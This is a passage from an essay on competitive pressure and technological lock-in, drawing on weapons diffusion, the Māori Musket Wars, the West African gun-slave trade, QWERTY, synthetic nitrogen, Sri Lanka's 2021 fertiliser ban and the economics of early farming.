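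A politician who already wants a railway may cite a foreign war because it is a convenient argument, so the speeches don't prove that fear was decisive. Even if it was, the pressure to adopt would not have been a trap, because foreign competition would have pushed the Swedes into something most of them were glad to have, despite opposition from landowners. The railways cut freight rates by more than half and travel times by nine-tenths. The wider data don't show a trap either, since Milner and Solstad measured how fast countries adopted technologies, not whether they were better off for it or what became of the slow ones.

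### Ten thousand years of weapons

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, used the Seshat databank, a collection of coded historical and archaeological evidence, to follow 35 areas of roughly 100 by 100 kilometres from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. For every century, they recorded which political unit ruled each area and which of 46 military technologies it used. The data covered 373 political units. The technologies fell into six groups: metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications. The researchers combined these into a single score and tried to predict it from conditions a century earlier.

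| Condition a century earlier | Effect on military technology |
|---|---|
| Iron working and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Related language to that of well-armed societies | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes | 0.027 |
| Crop yields | 0.020 |
| Size of the state | none detected |
| Sophistication of its government and infrastructure | none detected |

The numbers are in standard deviations, so an area one standard deviation higher in iron and cavalry would be 0.047 standard deviations higher in military technology a century later, with the other conditions equal. These effects look tiny because the area's own score in the previous century was by far the best predictor, but they add up over many centuries. Without the terms for past scores and language, the other conditions still explain about 72% of the variation.

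The last two rows surprised the researchers because a society's weapons depended much less on what kind of society it was than on which other societies it had contact with. They had expected big, well-organised states to arm themselves better, since such states have more people and money. The Arabian Peninsula had no large states in the early centuries CE, but it took up much of the Eurasian set of weapons around 300 CE, as trade brought it into contact with the Roman and Persian empires. Areas also came to have the same weapons, not just equally good ones. The first areas to share at least ten technologies with another area did so between 3000 and 2500 BCE, and the number of such areas grew in every later period.

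This is roughly what Dafoe's claim about scale would predict. Over centuries and across continents, local differences in government have little lasting effect, and societies in contact end up with much the same weapons. Turchin and colleagues suggest that iron and cavalry set off arms races.

Turchin and colleagues didn't measure arms races, though, and their hundred-year time step is too coarse to show one society arming because its neighbour had. Being near the Silk Routes brought both enemies and information, so a king there might have copied a crossbow because he feared it or merely because he had heard of it. The scores also don't distinguish societies that took up a weapon themselves, which Schmookler calls imitation, from those whose conquerors brought it with them, which he calls absorption. Part of the pattern may also come from the contrast between Eurasia and the Americas, which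 had no horses or iron weapons and lay far from the Silk Routes. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that they leave the weapons' effects on violence, equality and health to later work.

### The Musket Wars

The spread of firearms among rival societies can be traced almost purchase by purchase in New Zealand. After European traders brought muzzle-loading guns to the islands, Māori tribes fought a series of conflicts known as the Musket Wars, mostly between 1818 and 1840.

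The first guns in New Zealand gave no obvious advantage. Tribes initially owned only a few muskets and used them mainly to frighten people. At Moremonui in 1807–8, Ngāti Whātua fighters with traditional weapons ambushed and beat a Ngāpuhi force with muskets, according to *The musket-wars period*, an entry in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia. Two brothers of the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika died there.

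Hongi Hika drew the opposite conclusion: he and his wife and adviser Turikātuku believed that Ngāpuhi would be unbeatable with enough guns, according to *The Musket Wars*, a programme from the public broadcaster RNZ. He encouraged missionaries to settle nearby because settlements brought trade, though he never became a Christian. Ngāpuhi had a significant number of muskets by about 1818, and around 1821 he returned from Sydney with 300 more, according to the popular history site TheCollector. Tribes around present-day Auckland left the area because they feared his raids. In 1822 he launched a massive attack on the Waikato tribes to the south.

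The others responded by buying guns. Watters notes in *Musket wars* that they also tried diplomacy, arranged marriages, gifts and escape. But according to NZHistory, a government history site, all the tribes were soon trading for muskets. The fighting spread through the North Island to the South Island and on to the Chatham Islands, home of the Moriori. Every outcome on Schmookler's list occurred. Attackers killed or enslaved some groups, others fled, and those that survived in place did so by arming.

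Tribes traded mostly pigs and potatoes for the guns. They had to work much harder to produce enough for hundreds of muskets, and Te Ara adds that work returned to normal once a tribe had the guns it needed. Tribes also traded fish, flax and timber and, as DigitalNZ's *The Musket Wars 1818* records, preserved human heads and sometimes women. The same page claims that a tribe without muskets was completely defenceless. Moremonui suggests that this is too strong for the early years, but it must have been close to true by the 1820s.

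As many as 20,000 people may have died, directly or indirectly, out of a population of perhaps 100,000. Both figures are rough, and the tribes had fought each other before they had guns, so some of those deaths would have happened anyway. Even half that number would be about a tenth of the population.

The tribes could hold back from using muskets when they had a reason to. In 1819 two branches of Ngāpuhi, one led by Hongi Hika and the other by Te Morenga, fought each other with traditional weapons even though they had access to muskets. According to Te Ara, they did so because they were close kin and wanted to avoid heavy losses. Hongi Hika could expect his relatives not to use muskets either, but he had no such understanding with Ngāti Whātua or Waikato.

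Historians usually say the wars ended because nearly every tribe had muskets by the 1830s, people were exhausted, and Christianity was spreading. British rule followed in 1840. Māori builders had also strengthened the *pā*, or fortified village, by adding a trench and firing parapet behind the inner stockade, slopes angled for flanking fire, and bundles of green flax to absorb musket fire. It is hard to say how much each factor contributed, but the spread of guns and the new forts clearly removed the advantage that had made Hongi Hika's raids so destructive.

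If that is right, the tribes suffered terribly from the spread of muskets, but mainly before all of them were armed. Most of the killing took place while some tribes had many guns and others had few or none. Once every tribe had them, none could safely disarm alone, but massacres became rarer and the extra work stopped. The survivors' positions relative to one another had also changed, since the wars moved tribal boundaries.

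### Guns and captives in West Africa

Māori could get muskets mostly by growing more food to trade. In West Africa, the European traders who sold guns and gunpowder wanted captives in exchange. Historians have long suspected that this produced a *gun-slave cycle*, in which a ruler who feared his neighbours' raids needed guns for defence, so he raided others for captives to trade for them. The people he raided then needed guns as well.

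The economist Warren Whatley tested this in *The Gun-Slave Hypothesis and the 18th Century British Slave Trade* (2018). He compiled yearly figures for the gunpowder Britain shipped to Africa and the captives British traders shipped out, and found that the two moved together over the long run. When more gunpowder arrived in a year than that relationship would predict, exports of captives rose afterwards. The extra captives then drew in more gunpowder for another two or three years.

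Two trades can grow together without one causing the other. Whatley therefore repeated his analysis with non-lethal goods in place of gunpowder, one at a time, and the gunpowder result held up against the comparison. He also used spare capacity in the British gunpowder industry, which affected how much powder reached Africa but had little to do with conditions there. Both checks make it more likely that the powder itself mattered.

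They still concern totals for a whole trade, so they can't show whether a given ruler bought guns because he was afraid or because selling people had made him rich. The difference matters for the Moloch argument. A ruler who raided only in self-defence was trapped, and he might have welcomed a ban on the trade that bound his neighbours too. One who profited was more like the owner of the smoking factory, doing what he wanted at the expense of others. There were probably many rulers of both kinds. The captives suffered in either case, so any judgment of the trade should consider them as well as the buyers of guns.

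### Did Japan give up the gun?

People who doubt that societies must adopt their rivals' weapons or lose to them often cite Japan. Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns there in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and within a few decades armies were using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American essayist Noel Perrin argued that after the Tokugawa family unified the country around 1600, its government restricted gunmaking to licensed smiths and then ordered fewer and fewer guns, while warriors went back to the sword. By his account, an advanced society did without a weapon it had mastered for over two centuries. Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind and thought the case showed that people can choose to give up a powerful technology.

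David Howell, a historian of Japan, replies in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that the Japanese never gave up the gun. Guns were common in the countryside throughout the period. Hunters used them, as did farmers to drive wild animals off their crops, and officials licensed them and regarded them more or less as farm tools. Other historians add that regional lords kept guns in their armouries and that samurai went on studying gunnery.

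This seems to settle the factual question against Perrin's title. Japan kept its guns, but it stopped competing in firearms, and that still needs explaining. Guns largely fell out of military use because there was very little warfare, and Japanese gunmakers fell far behind those in Europe.

Unification explains much of this. The lords had bought guns to fight each other, and the Tokugawa government was now strong enough to stop them from fighting. It had the role that Steve wanted as King of the Lake. A lord who did without new guns no longer risked losing his lands to one who bought them. Geography and policy also reduced the threat from foreign rivals. Japan is a group of islands, the government restricted foreign trade and travel, and no outside power seriously tried to invade for two centuries. Milner and Solstad's theory would predict slow adoption under these conditions.

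Later events support the same reading. After American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports, the government and the lords quickly bought modern rifles, and they used them against each other in the civil war of the late 1860s. If a deep attachment to the sword had kept the Japanese from improving their guns, they would probably have resisted these rifles too.

Perrin could still be right about motives. Security allowed Japan to neglect the gun, but it didn't require it, and a unified government might have gone on improving its weapons out of pride or caution. The samurai's regard for swords and the government's wish to keep its subjects under control may explain why it didn't. That fits Dafoe's point about scale quite well: culture decided what to do with the room that a lack of rivals had left. But the case can't show that a country could do the same with an armed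 enemy next door, which is the situation Perrin cared about. (Arms-control treaties are an attempt to manage it by other means.)

### States seldom die

Selection among animals works because many of them die young, but conquest has removed almost no recognised states since 1945. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition of other countries drove it out within seven months. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and still exists. If backward states nearly always survive, it is hard to see what eliminates their backward practices.

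Part of the answer is that a state can lose a great deal without dying. It can lose territory, trade or the ability to refuse a demand, as Japan found in 1853. Rulers know this and act before it happens. In 1931, in a speech that Milner and Solstad quote, Stalin said the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten or go under. (He was also justifying a policy that he wanted for other reasons, as rulers who talk about foreign threats often are.)

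The selection argument was attractive because it needed no calculating players, and this answer brings them back. If technologies spread because frightened rulers imitate their rivals, those rulers can make mistakes, overestimate a threat or reach an agreement. The argument then depends again on the games in which distrust or temptation is the obstacle.

Simple arithmetic suggests how quickly blind selection alone could spread a practice. Suppose 1% of people live in societies with the practice, and their numbers grow 10% more in each generation than everyone else's. The two groups would be equal in size after about 48 generations, or 1,200 years at 25 years per generation, because the ratio between them starts at 1 to 99 and 1.1 multiplied by itself 48 times is roughly 99. With an advantage of only 1%, it would take about 460 generations, or 11,500 years, which is about as long as people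 have farmed.

Differences in growth and survival could therefore explain some of the convergence that Turchin and colleagues found over thousands of years, and perhaps the spread of farmers. They can't be the main explanation of the Musket Wars, because guns went from a curiosity to a necessity in less than one generation. People like Hongi Hika and the chiefs who feared him acquired guns deliberately.

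The same figures show how slack protects inferior practices. A custom that makes a society 1% less competitive per generation can last for all of recorded history, and something else will probably change long before selection removes it. Selection can act much faster when a technology lets one side overrun the other in a single season. Whether a society can safely refuse such a technology depends on the size of the disadvantage and on its neighbours, and both can change quickly. Ngāti Whātua could still win without guns in 1808, but by the 1820s no tribe within reach of Ngāpuhi could count on doing so.

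## How societies come to depend on a technology

By the 1820s no Māori tribe near Ngāpuhi could safely give up its muskets while Ngāpuhi kept theirs. The only obstacle to giving them up was what other tribes might do. If all the tribes had agreed to get rid of their muskets at the same time, they could have gone on living much as before, because they still knew how to fight with traditional weapons and didn't need muskets to grow potatoes.

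By contrast, the town that outgrew its wells would run short of water without its pipes. No rival would punish it for turning them off, and an agreement among all towns to give up pipes wouldn't help it.

We can tell the two obstacles apart by asking whether everyone who uses a technology could stop tomorrow if they all agreed to and nobody cheated. The fish farmers, the students on TikTok and the trading firms in London could, so each group can stop together even though no member can stop alone. The town could not, because it has lost the means to live without the technology.

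A society that can't stop using a technology tomorrow might be able to stop in thirty years if it spends that time building an alternative, so it also matters how long stopping would take and how much the society would have to give up. That sacrifice can grow for several reasons, some easier to reverse than others.

### Returns that rise with the number of users

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the Stanford economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can lock a market into one of two competing technologies more or less by accident.

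In his model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses technology A or B and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half B, but each earlier sale of a technology makes it worth more to the next buyer, for example because engineers have learnt from its use. With invented numbers, a buyer might value his natural favourite at 10 and the other technology at 7.5, plus 1 for each earlier sale of that technology.

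| Buyer | Natural favourite | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Total sales, A–B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1–0 |
| 2 | B | 8.5 | 10 | B | 1–1 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 8.5 | A | 2–1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 8.5 | A | 3–1 |
| 5 | B | 10.5 | 11 | B | 3–2 |
| 6 | A | 13 | 9.5 | A | 4–2 |
| 7 | A | 14 | 9.5 | A | 5–2 |
| 8 | B | 12.5 | 12 | A | 6–2 |

The first seven buyers all get their favourites. The eighth prefers B, but A is three sales ahead, which outweighs his preference. He buys A, and so does everyone after him. With these numbers, the market locks in as soon as either technology is three ahead, which takes nine buyers on average. Each technology is equally likely to win. Even someone who knew what both kinds of buyer wanted couldn't predict the winner, because it depends on the order in which buyers happen to arrive.

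A technology is more likely to win if the people who prefer it have the stronger preference. If people who prefer A switched to B only when B led by six, but people who prefer B switched to A when A led by only three, A would win two times in three, since 6/(6 + 3) = 2/3.

The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers are alike, and technology A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with each sale, while B starts at 4 and gains 2. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after him. A is worth 109 to the hundredth buyer. B would have been worth 202 to him if everyone before him had bought it, but because nobody did, it is still worth only 4, and a subsidy of less than 105 won't persuade him to choose it.

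Whether the users could leave A together depends on why it improved. If its value comes from other people choosing it, they only need to agree to switch. Arthur's opening example is an island whose drivers must settle on one side of the road. No driver can safely change sides alone, but all of them can change at once, as the Swedes did one night in September 1967. Agreement is not enough if A's value comes from experience, because a hundred people who moved to B together would each start with an undeveloped machine worth 4 and have to put up with it while engineers improved it.

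*Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of its neighbours use it. Neighbouring railways could agree to switch to a better gauge, but they would then have to move their rails.

Some technologies, such as hydroelectric dams, don't behave like this. The best dam sites go first, so each new dam tends to be less attractive than the last, and other sources of power keep a share of the market. Arthur also notes that two technologies can coexist if the gains from experience run out soon enough. But people's expectations can strengthen lock-in, according to the abstract of the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). A buyer who expects everyone to end up with A has a reason to buy it before it is ahead.

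### The dispute over QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of an inferior technology that won. Christopher Sholes, who designed an early typewriter, found in 1873 that an alphabetical arrangement made the keys jam. He spread the letters out so that the typing bars usually came up from different directions, and the Remington factory made about a thousand of the machines. Typists then learnt QWERTY because employers had the machines, so employers kept buying machines with the layout that typists knew.

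Arthur called QWERTY "manifestly inefficient" for touch typing and mentioned reports that the Dvorak layout, invented in 1932, was 35% faster. The economic historian Paul David made the story famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He cited wartime US Navy tests in which typists who switched to Dvorak produced enough extra work to repay the cost of their retraining within about ten days.

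The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy had compared its groups of typists badly and that August Dvorak, who stood to gain from the result, was probably involved in the tests. They preferred a 1956 US government study, in which typists who switched to the new layout took about a month to regain their old speed, then improved more slowly than QWERTY typists who were given more practice. They added that QWERTY had faced many rival keyboards in its early decades, so it didn't win merely because it came first.

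They seem to be right about the keyboard. Anyone with a computer can now switch to Dvorak in the settings without buying anything or waiting for anyone else, yet hardly anyone does. More people would probably switch if a few weeks' practice made them a third faster. The gain may be only a few per cent, which may not be worth the trouble.

This leaves Arthur's mechanism intact but makes it harder to believe that badly inferior technologies often survive for long. He assumes that nobody owns A or B. If a firm owned B and knew how good it could become, it might give away the first hundred units. Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguish an outcome that people regret with hindsight from one they could have improved for a net gain, and they think the latter is rare. Arthur's other examples don't settle the matter. Citing a 1970 NASA study, he suggests that steam cars might have been as good as petrol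 cars if engineers had worked on them as hard, but nobody can test this because steam cars never had that century of development.

### Investments, skills and incomes

People also build other things around a technology. In Sri Lanka, scientists bred high-yielding rice assuming that farmers would use plenty of chemical fertiliser, according to IWMI, an international water research institute based in Colombo. A farmer who gives up either the rice or the fertiliser may therefore have to replace both.

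Sewers are a less obvious example. According to TABLE's guide *Nitrogen in the Food System* (2024), human waste contains nitrogen equal to a quarter to a third of the synthetic nitrogen people use. But modern treatment plants are designed to turn that nitrogen back into harmless gas. Cities would need to rebuild an enormous amount of infrastructure to return most of the nitrogen to the fields.

Skills can disappear as well. Farmers who have bought fertiliser for decades may not know how to make enough good compost, and the people who could have taught them may have died. A society can relearn a lost skill, but this usually takes time. Some people worry that AI will cause skills to be lost in other kinds of work.

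Some people's income also depends on the technology. Sri Lanka began subsidising fertiliser for rice in 1962 to persuade farmers to grow the new varieties. Governments kept paying long after the farmers had switched, apart from a break in the early 1990s. The lobbyists Milner and Solstad describe tried to block new technologies because they owned the old kind. Once the new technologies are established, people who earn their income from them defend them in turn. Their resistance makes an agreement on joint exit harder to reach, though an enforced agreement could still overcome it.

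David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described the resulting problem for governments, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time people know, they have arranged so much around it that change is slow and expensive. He recommended keeping technologies flexible and introducing them in small steps, so that people could learn from mistakes while it was still cheap to correct them.

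This advice is easier to follow with some technologies than others, just as a town can try a new bus route for a month but can't try doubling its population.

### Who eats because of synthetic nitrogen

Plants need nitrogen, but most can't use nitrogen gas, which makes up 78% of the air. The Haber–Bosch process makes ammonia by combining this gas with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure, using iron as a catalyst. The German chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent for the reaction in 1908, and Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process that now supplies most of the world's nitrogen fertiliser.

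*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, 2008) estimated that this nitrogen fed 44% of the world's people in 2000 and 48% in 2008. It estimated how many people farmers could have fed without the nitrogen and subtracted that number from the actual population. Nobody can observe how much other improvements since 1950, such as better seeds and machinery, would have raised productivity without the fertiliser, so the paper assumed 20% by 2000. If the true figure were 40%, simple rescaling would lower the share for 2000 from 44% to about 35%.

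Other estimates mostly fall between 40% and 50%, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017). Whatever the exact share, this is the town with the wells on a global scale. In 1908 a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people, and by 2008 it supported 4.3. The extra people can't go back to a food supply that never fed them. (Population growth after the invention of farming raises the same problem.)

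The older sources of nitrogen are a weaker fallback than they seem. Farmers used to rely on manure and on legumes such as beans, which capture nitrogen from the air with the help of bacteria. There is far more manure today, partly because animals eat crops grown with synthetic fertiliser. Without that fertiliser, much of the nitrogen in the manure would eventually disappear too.

The nearly half of humanity that depends on Haber–Bosch nitrogen could be fed with less of it. In 2005 farmers used about 100 million tonnes of Haber–Bosch nitrogen, while people ate only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen in their food. Much of the rest escaped into air and water. People in rich countries also eat more meat than they need, and crops fed to animals yield much less food than crops eaten directly.

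Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui (2023), in *Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity depends on diets, land use*, modelled how many people today's farmland could feed without synthetic nitrogen. If farmers kept wasting as much nitrogen as they do now, it could feed between 3 and 7.4 billion, and the top of that range requires growing no crops for animal feed. The world has more than 8 billion people, so there would not be enough food for everyone if all countries gave up synthetic nitrogen together tomorrow. The limit could rise to 13.9 billion if crops took up 70% of the nitrogen on cropland instead of 44% and farmers recovered 80% of the nitrogen in manure instead of 35%, but those are very ambitious targets. The model also assumes that trade delivers food wherever people need it.

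Other researchers disagree about how far such changes could go. Barbieri and colleagues found in *Global option space for organic agriculture is delimited by nitrogen availability* that a fully organic world would produce 36% less food. They thought that 40–60% of farmland could become organic if governments reorganised livestock farming and people ate fewer calories. Morais (2021) is more optimistic and found that organic and conventional farming perform about equally well when both are fully optimised. The website Resilience, which compared the two studies, reports that Morais considers a wholly organic world feasible with enough other measures. But both sides are discussing a long reorganisation, and neither gives any reason to think the world could abandon conventional farming abruptly.

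### Sri Lanka's ban

On 22 April 2021 Sri Lanka's president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, announced a ban on importing chemical fertilisers and pesticides, which became law and took effect on 6 May. As recently as the previous September, his agriculture minister had been planning to increase the use of organic fertiliser by up to 30% over three years.

The government said the ban was meant to protect people's health, especially from a kidney disease of unknown cause in the north-central farming region. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found nothing that justified a nationwide ban. Money was probably the more important reason, because Sri Lanka was running out of foreign currency and spent about $400 million a year on fertiliser imports and subsidies. *Reforming Fertilizer Import Policies for Sustainable Intensification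 of Agricultural Systems* (Weerahewa, Senaratne and Babu, August 2021) called money the main motive and predicted lower yields and a bigger bill for imported food.

They were right. Rice production fell by 20% within six months, according to Modern Farmer's *Sri Lanka’s Organic Experiment Went Very, Very Wrong* (2022), and the country had to spend $450 million on imported rice, more than the ban was meant to save in a year. Genetic Literacy Project's *Sri Lanka's tragic legacy* (2024) reports a fall of almost 40% from 2021 to 2022. The figures cover different periods, and the ban would have most affected the larger of Sri Lanka's two annual crops, which is sown in September and harvested by March. Global Press Journal reports that the rice harvest in the northern district of Vavuniya dropped by about half.

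The figures for tea, the main export, are less reliable. *Sri Lanka’s tragic organic farming experiment*, in the trade publication Eurofresh Distribution, puts the fall in production at 18% but doesn't make the period clear. Modern Farmer gives an estimated loss of $425 million.

None of these numbers isolates the effect of fertiliser. The government had banned pesticides at the same time, and in one survey about three quarters of farmers reported more insects, disease and weeds. Some farmers also left land unplanted, and the wider economic crisis made farming harder.

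After protests from farmers and strong pressure from the plantations, the government lifted the ban on 24 November 2021, seven months after announcing it. Importers still couldn't buy enough fertiliser because they were short of foreign currency. Prices had also risen by more than 25%, according to Mongabay's *How Sri Lanka's forced organic transition crippled its tea industry* (2022). Supplies improved only slowly in 2023, after a $3 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund.

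### How much of the failure was haste?

The haste did a lot of damage. Farmers didn't know how to switch (S&P Global, 2022), and 95% of those who started making compost couldn't produce the recommended minimum. New suppliers sold poor compost, including mud from reservoirs. The authorities rejected a large shipment of seaweed fertiliser from China over worries about microbes.

To find out whether a slower change could have worked, Drechsel and colleagues also calculated how much of the nitrogen needed for rice could come from Sri Lanka's own compost, straw, manure and other waste. One calculation used what was available in 2021. The other assumed the country had until 2025 to prepare, by which time it would collect at least 80% of its biodegradable waste and 95% of the sludge in its septic tanks.

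| | Cost of buying the missing nitrogen as urea |
|---|---|
| Before the ban | $114 million a year |
| Organic sources available in 2021 | $95 million |
| Organic sources after preparing until 2025 | $55 million |

Four years of preparation would therefore have removed about two fifths of the shortfall that remained in 2021. The other three fifths came from a lack of raw material, which is dependence in the strict sense. Importing organic fertiliser would not have solved the money problem either, because even after the preparation, enough Chinese seaweed fertiliser to fill the gap would have cost $159 million a year, more than the urea it would have replaced.

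This split applies to nitrogen, and harvests don't change in proportion to it. TABLE notes that each extra unit of fertiliser adds less to the crop than the one before, so losing half the nitrogen would usually reduce the rice harvest by less than half. But the calculation could also understate the loss, because it assumes that all the available organic material goes to rice, with none left for tea, coconut or rubber, and that plants can use the nitrogen in compost as quickly as the nitrogen in urea. Replacing 100 kilograms of urea also takes about 2.4 tonnes of good compost, which a farmer has to make or buy, carry to his field and spread.

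A slower ban would probably have done much less harm but still failed to replace chemical fertiliser completely, which was its declared aim. Sri Lanka might have managed with considerably less fertiliser, though. Decades of subsidies had encouraged farmers to use too much, so they could have cut some of the excess without losing much of the crop.

Sri Lanka banned synthetic fertiliser without other countries joining it, but rivals had little to do with the ban's failure. In one respect acting alone helped, because Sri Lanka could buy rice from countries that still used fertiliser. In an arms race, by contrast, a country is safer giving up a weapon if its rivals do too. A single small country with enough foreign currency could perhaps stop using synthetic nitrogen and import the food it no longer grew, but the world as a whole has nowhere to import food from.

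### Dependence on something good

Synthetic nitrogen is therefore strong evidence that the fourth premise, that nobody can go back, can hold for a technology, but it doesn't support the third, that everyone is worse off than if nobody had adopted it. People can't go back to farming without synthetic nitrogen largely because it feeds so many of them, and depending on it for that reason doesn't give them grounds to wish that nobody had invented it.

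The third premise might still be true of nitrogen for other reasons. Haber also wanted ammonia for explosives, and Erisman links the process to 100–150 million deaths in the wars of the twentieth century, though many of those wars would presumably have happened anyway. Escaped nitrogen pollutes rivers and coasts and adds to global warming. These harms have to be weighed against the several billion lives the fertiliser has supported. Many of those people would never have been born without it, and people disagree about whether being born counts as a benefit to them.

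TABLE cites an estimate that the harm from farm nitrogen in Europe, measured by what people would pay to avoid it, is substantially greater than the economic benefit to farming. That is a good reason for Europeans to use less nitrogen. It also cites an estimate that the world could cut nitrogen emissions by 32% without changing diets, with benefits 25 times the cost. So even when nobody can abandon a technology, people may be able to use it much better.

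## Farming as a one-way change

Few of the billions of people who depend on synthetic fertiliser wish that nobody had invented it, but several well-known writers do wish that about farming. In *The Worst Mistake In The History Of The Human Race*, the American scientist Jared Diamond (1987) called it "a catastrophe from which we have never recovered" and blamed it for poor diets, epidemics, tyranny and inequality. His evidence included skeletons from Greece and Turkey, where men's average height fell from about 5 feet 9 inches at the end of the ice age to 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC. He thought farming spread anyway because farmers had more children and could drive off the healthier hunters by outnumbering them.

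Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, called farming history's biggest fraud in *Sapiens* (2011). In his account, people planted a little more wheat each generation because they expected an easier life, but they also had more children, who ate the extra food. By the time life had become harder, nobody remembered living any other way. He argues that a village that had grown from 100 people to 110 could not go back to foraging, because ten people would have had to starve and nobody would have volunteered.

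Between them, Diamond and Harari assert the first four premises. Farmers had an advantage over *foragers* (people who live by hunting and gathering), so foragers had to take up farming or lose their land. Everyone ended up worse off, and nobody could go back to foraging.

### What the bones show

The main evidence that early farmers lived worse comes from their skeletons. Most studies since the 1980s have found that people became shorter when they took up farming, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, though a few found no change or a small temporary rise. Farmers ate a narrower range of foods and could starve if a crop failed. They also lived closer together, which exposed them to more infections. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe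 and found stunted growth after farming arrived, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

Height can be a misleading measure of nutrition if the farmers and foragers came from different populations. European foragers carried genes for tallness, and the height predicted from people's genes dropped sharply when farming arrived, according to *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia*. The farmers would therefore have been shorter on average even if they had eaten as well as the foragers.

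Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, dealt with this problem by taking DNA and bone measurements from the same 167 prehistoric Europeans. They compared each person's height, estimated from the bones, with the height predicted from the person's genes. Relative to this prediction, people from the Neolithic, the period when farming spread, were 3.82 cm shorter than earlier people. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. When the researchers also allowed for ancestry across the whole genome, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, which chance would produce about 12% of the time.

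So early European farmers were probably shorter than they could have been, but the evidence is weaker than Diamond's figures suggest. His figure of six inches is about four times the larger of these two estimates, although the regions and periods differ.

Shorter people aren't necessarily worse off, either. In the central Mediterranean, early farmers had smaller bodies, but their population was growing. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that their bodies may have put energy into having children or fighting disease at the expense of growth. The people themselves may have seen more frequent pregnancies as a burden or as something they wanted, and we can't tell which from their bones.

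### Did farming save work?

People may also have become sick because they lived close to each other and their animals, even if farming was a better way of getting food. The economist Samuel Bowles raised this possibility in New Scientist (2011). He tested it in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (Bowles, 2011) by estimating how much food an hour of work produced, from data on recent foragers and on farmers who used hand tools.

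For farmers, he counted the hours in the field and the work of dehusking and grinding cereals, which sometimes took half or more of the total time. He also counted the work of growing grain that would be lost in storage or kept for seed. After these adjustments, farming returned 1,041 kilocalories per hour, about 63% of the 1,662 from foraging. The figure falls to 58% when he also allows for the risk of relying on a few crops and the months between planting and eating.

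Most of the likely errors favour the farmers. Recent farmers have metal tools and better crops than the first farmers had. For example, people can eat 76% of a harvest of modern einkorn wheat but only 46% of a harvest of the wild kind. Recent foragers often live on poor land because farmers took the better land. Recent farmers may have less land each than the first farmers did, but Bowles raised the recent farmers' figures by 8% to allow for this. The main weakness is that the foraging average comes from only a handful of groups with very different returns. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance is less than 1 in 200 on one statistical test and about 8 in 100 on another.

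If farming yielded so little food per hour, it is strange that anyone started. Bowles argues that a forager deciding whether to plant something compares gardening with his least productive hour of foraging, not his average one. Suppose his best hours bring 2,500 kilocalories each from large game, but his last hour each day brings 700 from tiny wild seeds. He gains by spending that last hour on a garden that returns 1,000. But this explains only a little farming. Once he has given up the seeds, his remaining foraging yields far more than extra gardening would, so he should stay mostly a forager, as many peoples did for thousands of years.

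The advantage in the first premise was therefore a larger population, rather than a better living for less work. Farming produced more food per hectare, and mothers who no longer moved between camps could raise more children, so a farming people could outnumber its neighbours even if its members ate worse.

### An arms race over food

*Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition* (Rowthorn and Seabright, 2010) explains how people could adopt farming even if everybody understood its consequences. Farmers have fields, herds and full granaries, so they can't disappear into the forest when raiders come. They have to build walls and stand guard. But a band that can defend itself can also attack, and its walls give its raiders somewhere safe to return to. Its neighbours then need more defences.

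In the model, two equal bands divide their time between hunting, farming and "warfare", which includes both guarding food and stealing it. Each extra hour of hunting or farming brings in less than the last. The share of its food that a band loses depends on how much time it spends on warfare compared with its rival, and crop losses are more sensitive to that balance than game losses. Each band chooses the division of time that gives it the most to eat, taking the other's choice as given.

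Better farming makes an hour of work produce more, but it also makes an hour of raiding or guarding more valuable, so both bands shift people out of food production. Since the bands are evenly matched, each steals as much as it loses, and neither gains from the extra effort. Suppose hunters spend 10% of their time on warfare and farming raises output per working hour by 20%. If farmers spend 33% of their time on warfare, they end up with 1.2 × 0.67, or about 0.80, units of food, compared with 0.90 for the hunters. This calculation leaves out diminishing returns. In three of the researchers' examples, the share of time spent on warfare at the worst point is 22%, 33% and 55%. They consider the last extreme.

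The result depends on how vulnerable crops are compared with game. Let *a* measure how fast returns to work diminish, from 0 (not at all) up to 1, and let V be the vulnerability of crops divided by that of game. In this model, however unproductive farming is, it can leave the bands with less food than hunting alone only if V is greater than 1/(1 − *a*). If *a* is one half, for example, crops must be more than twice as vulnerable as game. If farming does make the bands poorer, they recover once it becomes productive enough.

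Rowthorn and Seabright also calculate what happens when a small improvement in farming becomes available to two bands that already farm a little. The table, taken from the example with the heaviest burden of warfare, gives the change in each band's food per unit of improvement, with band A's first.

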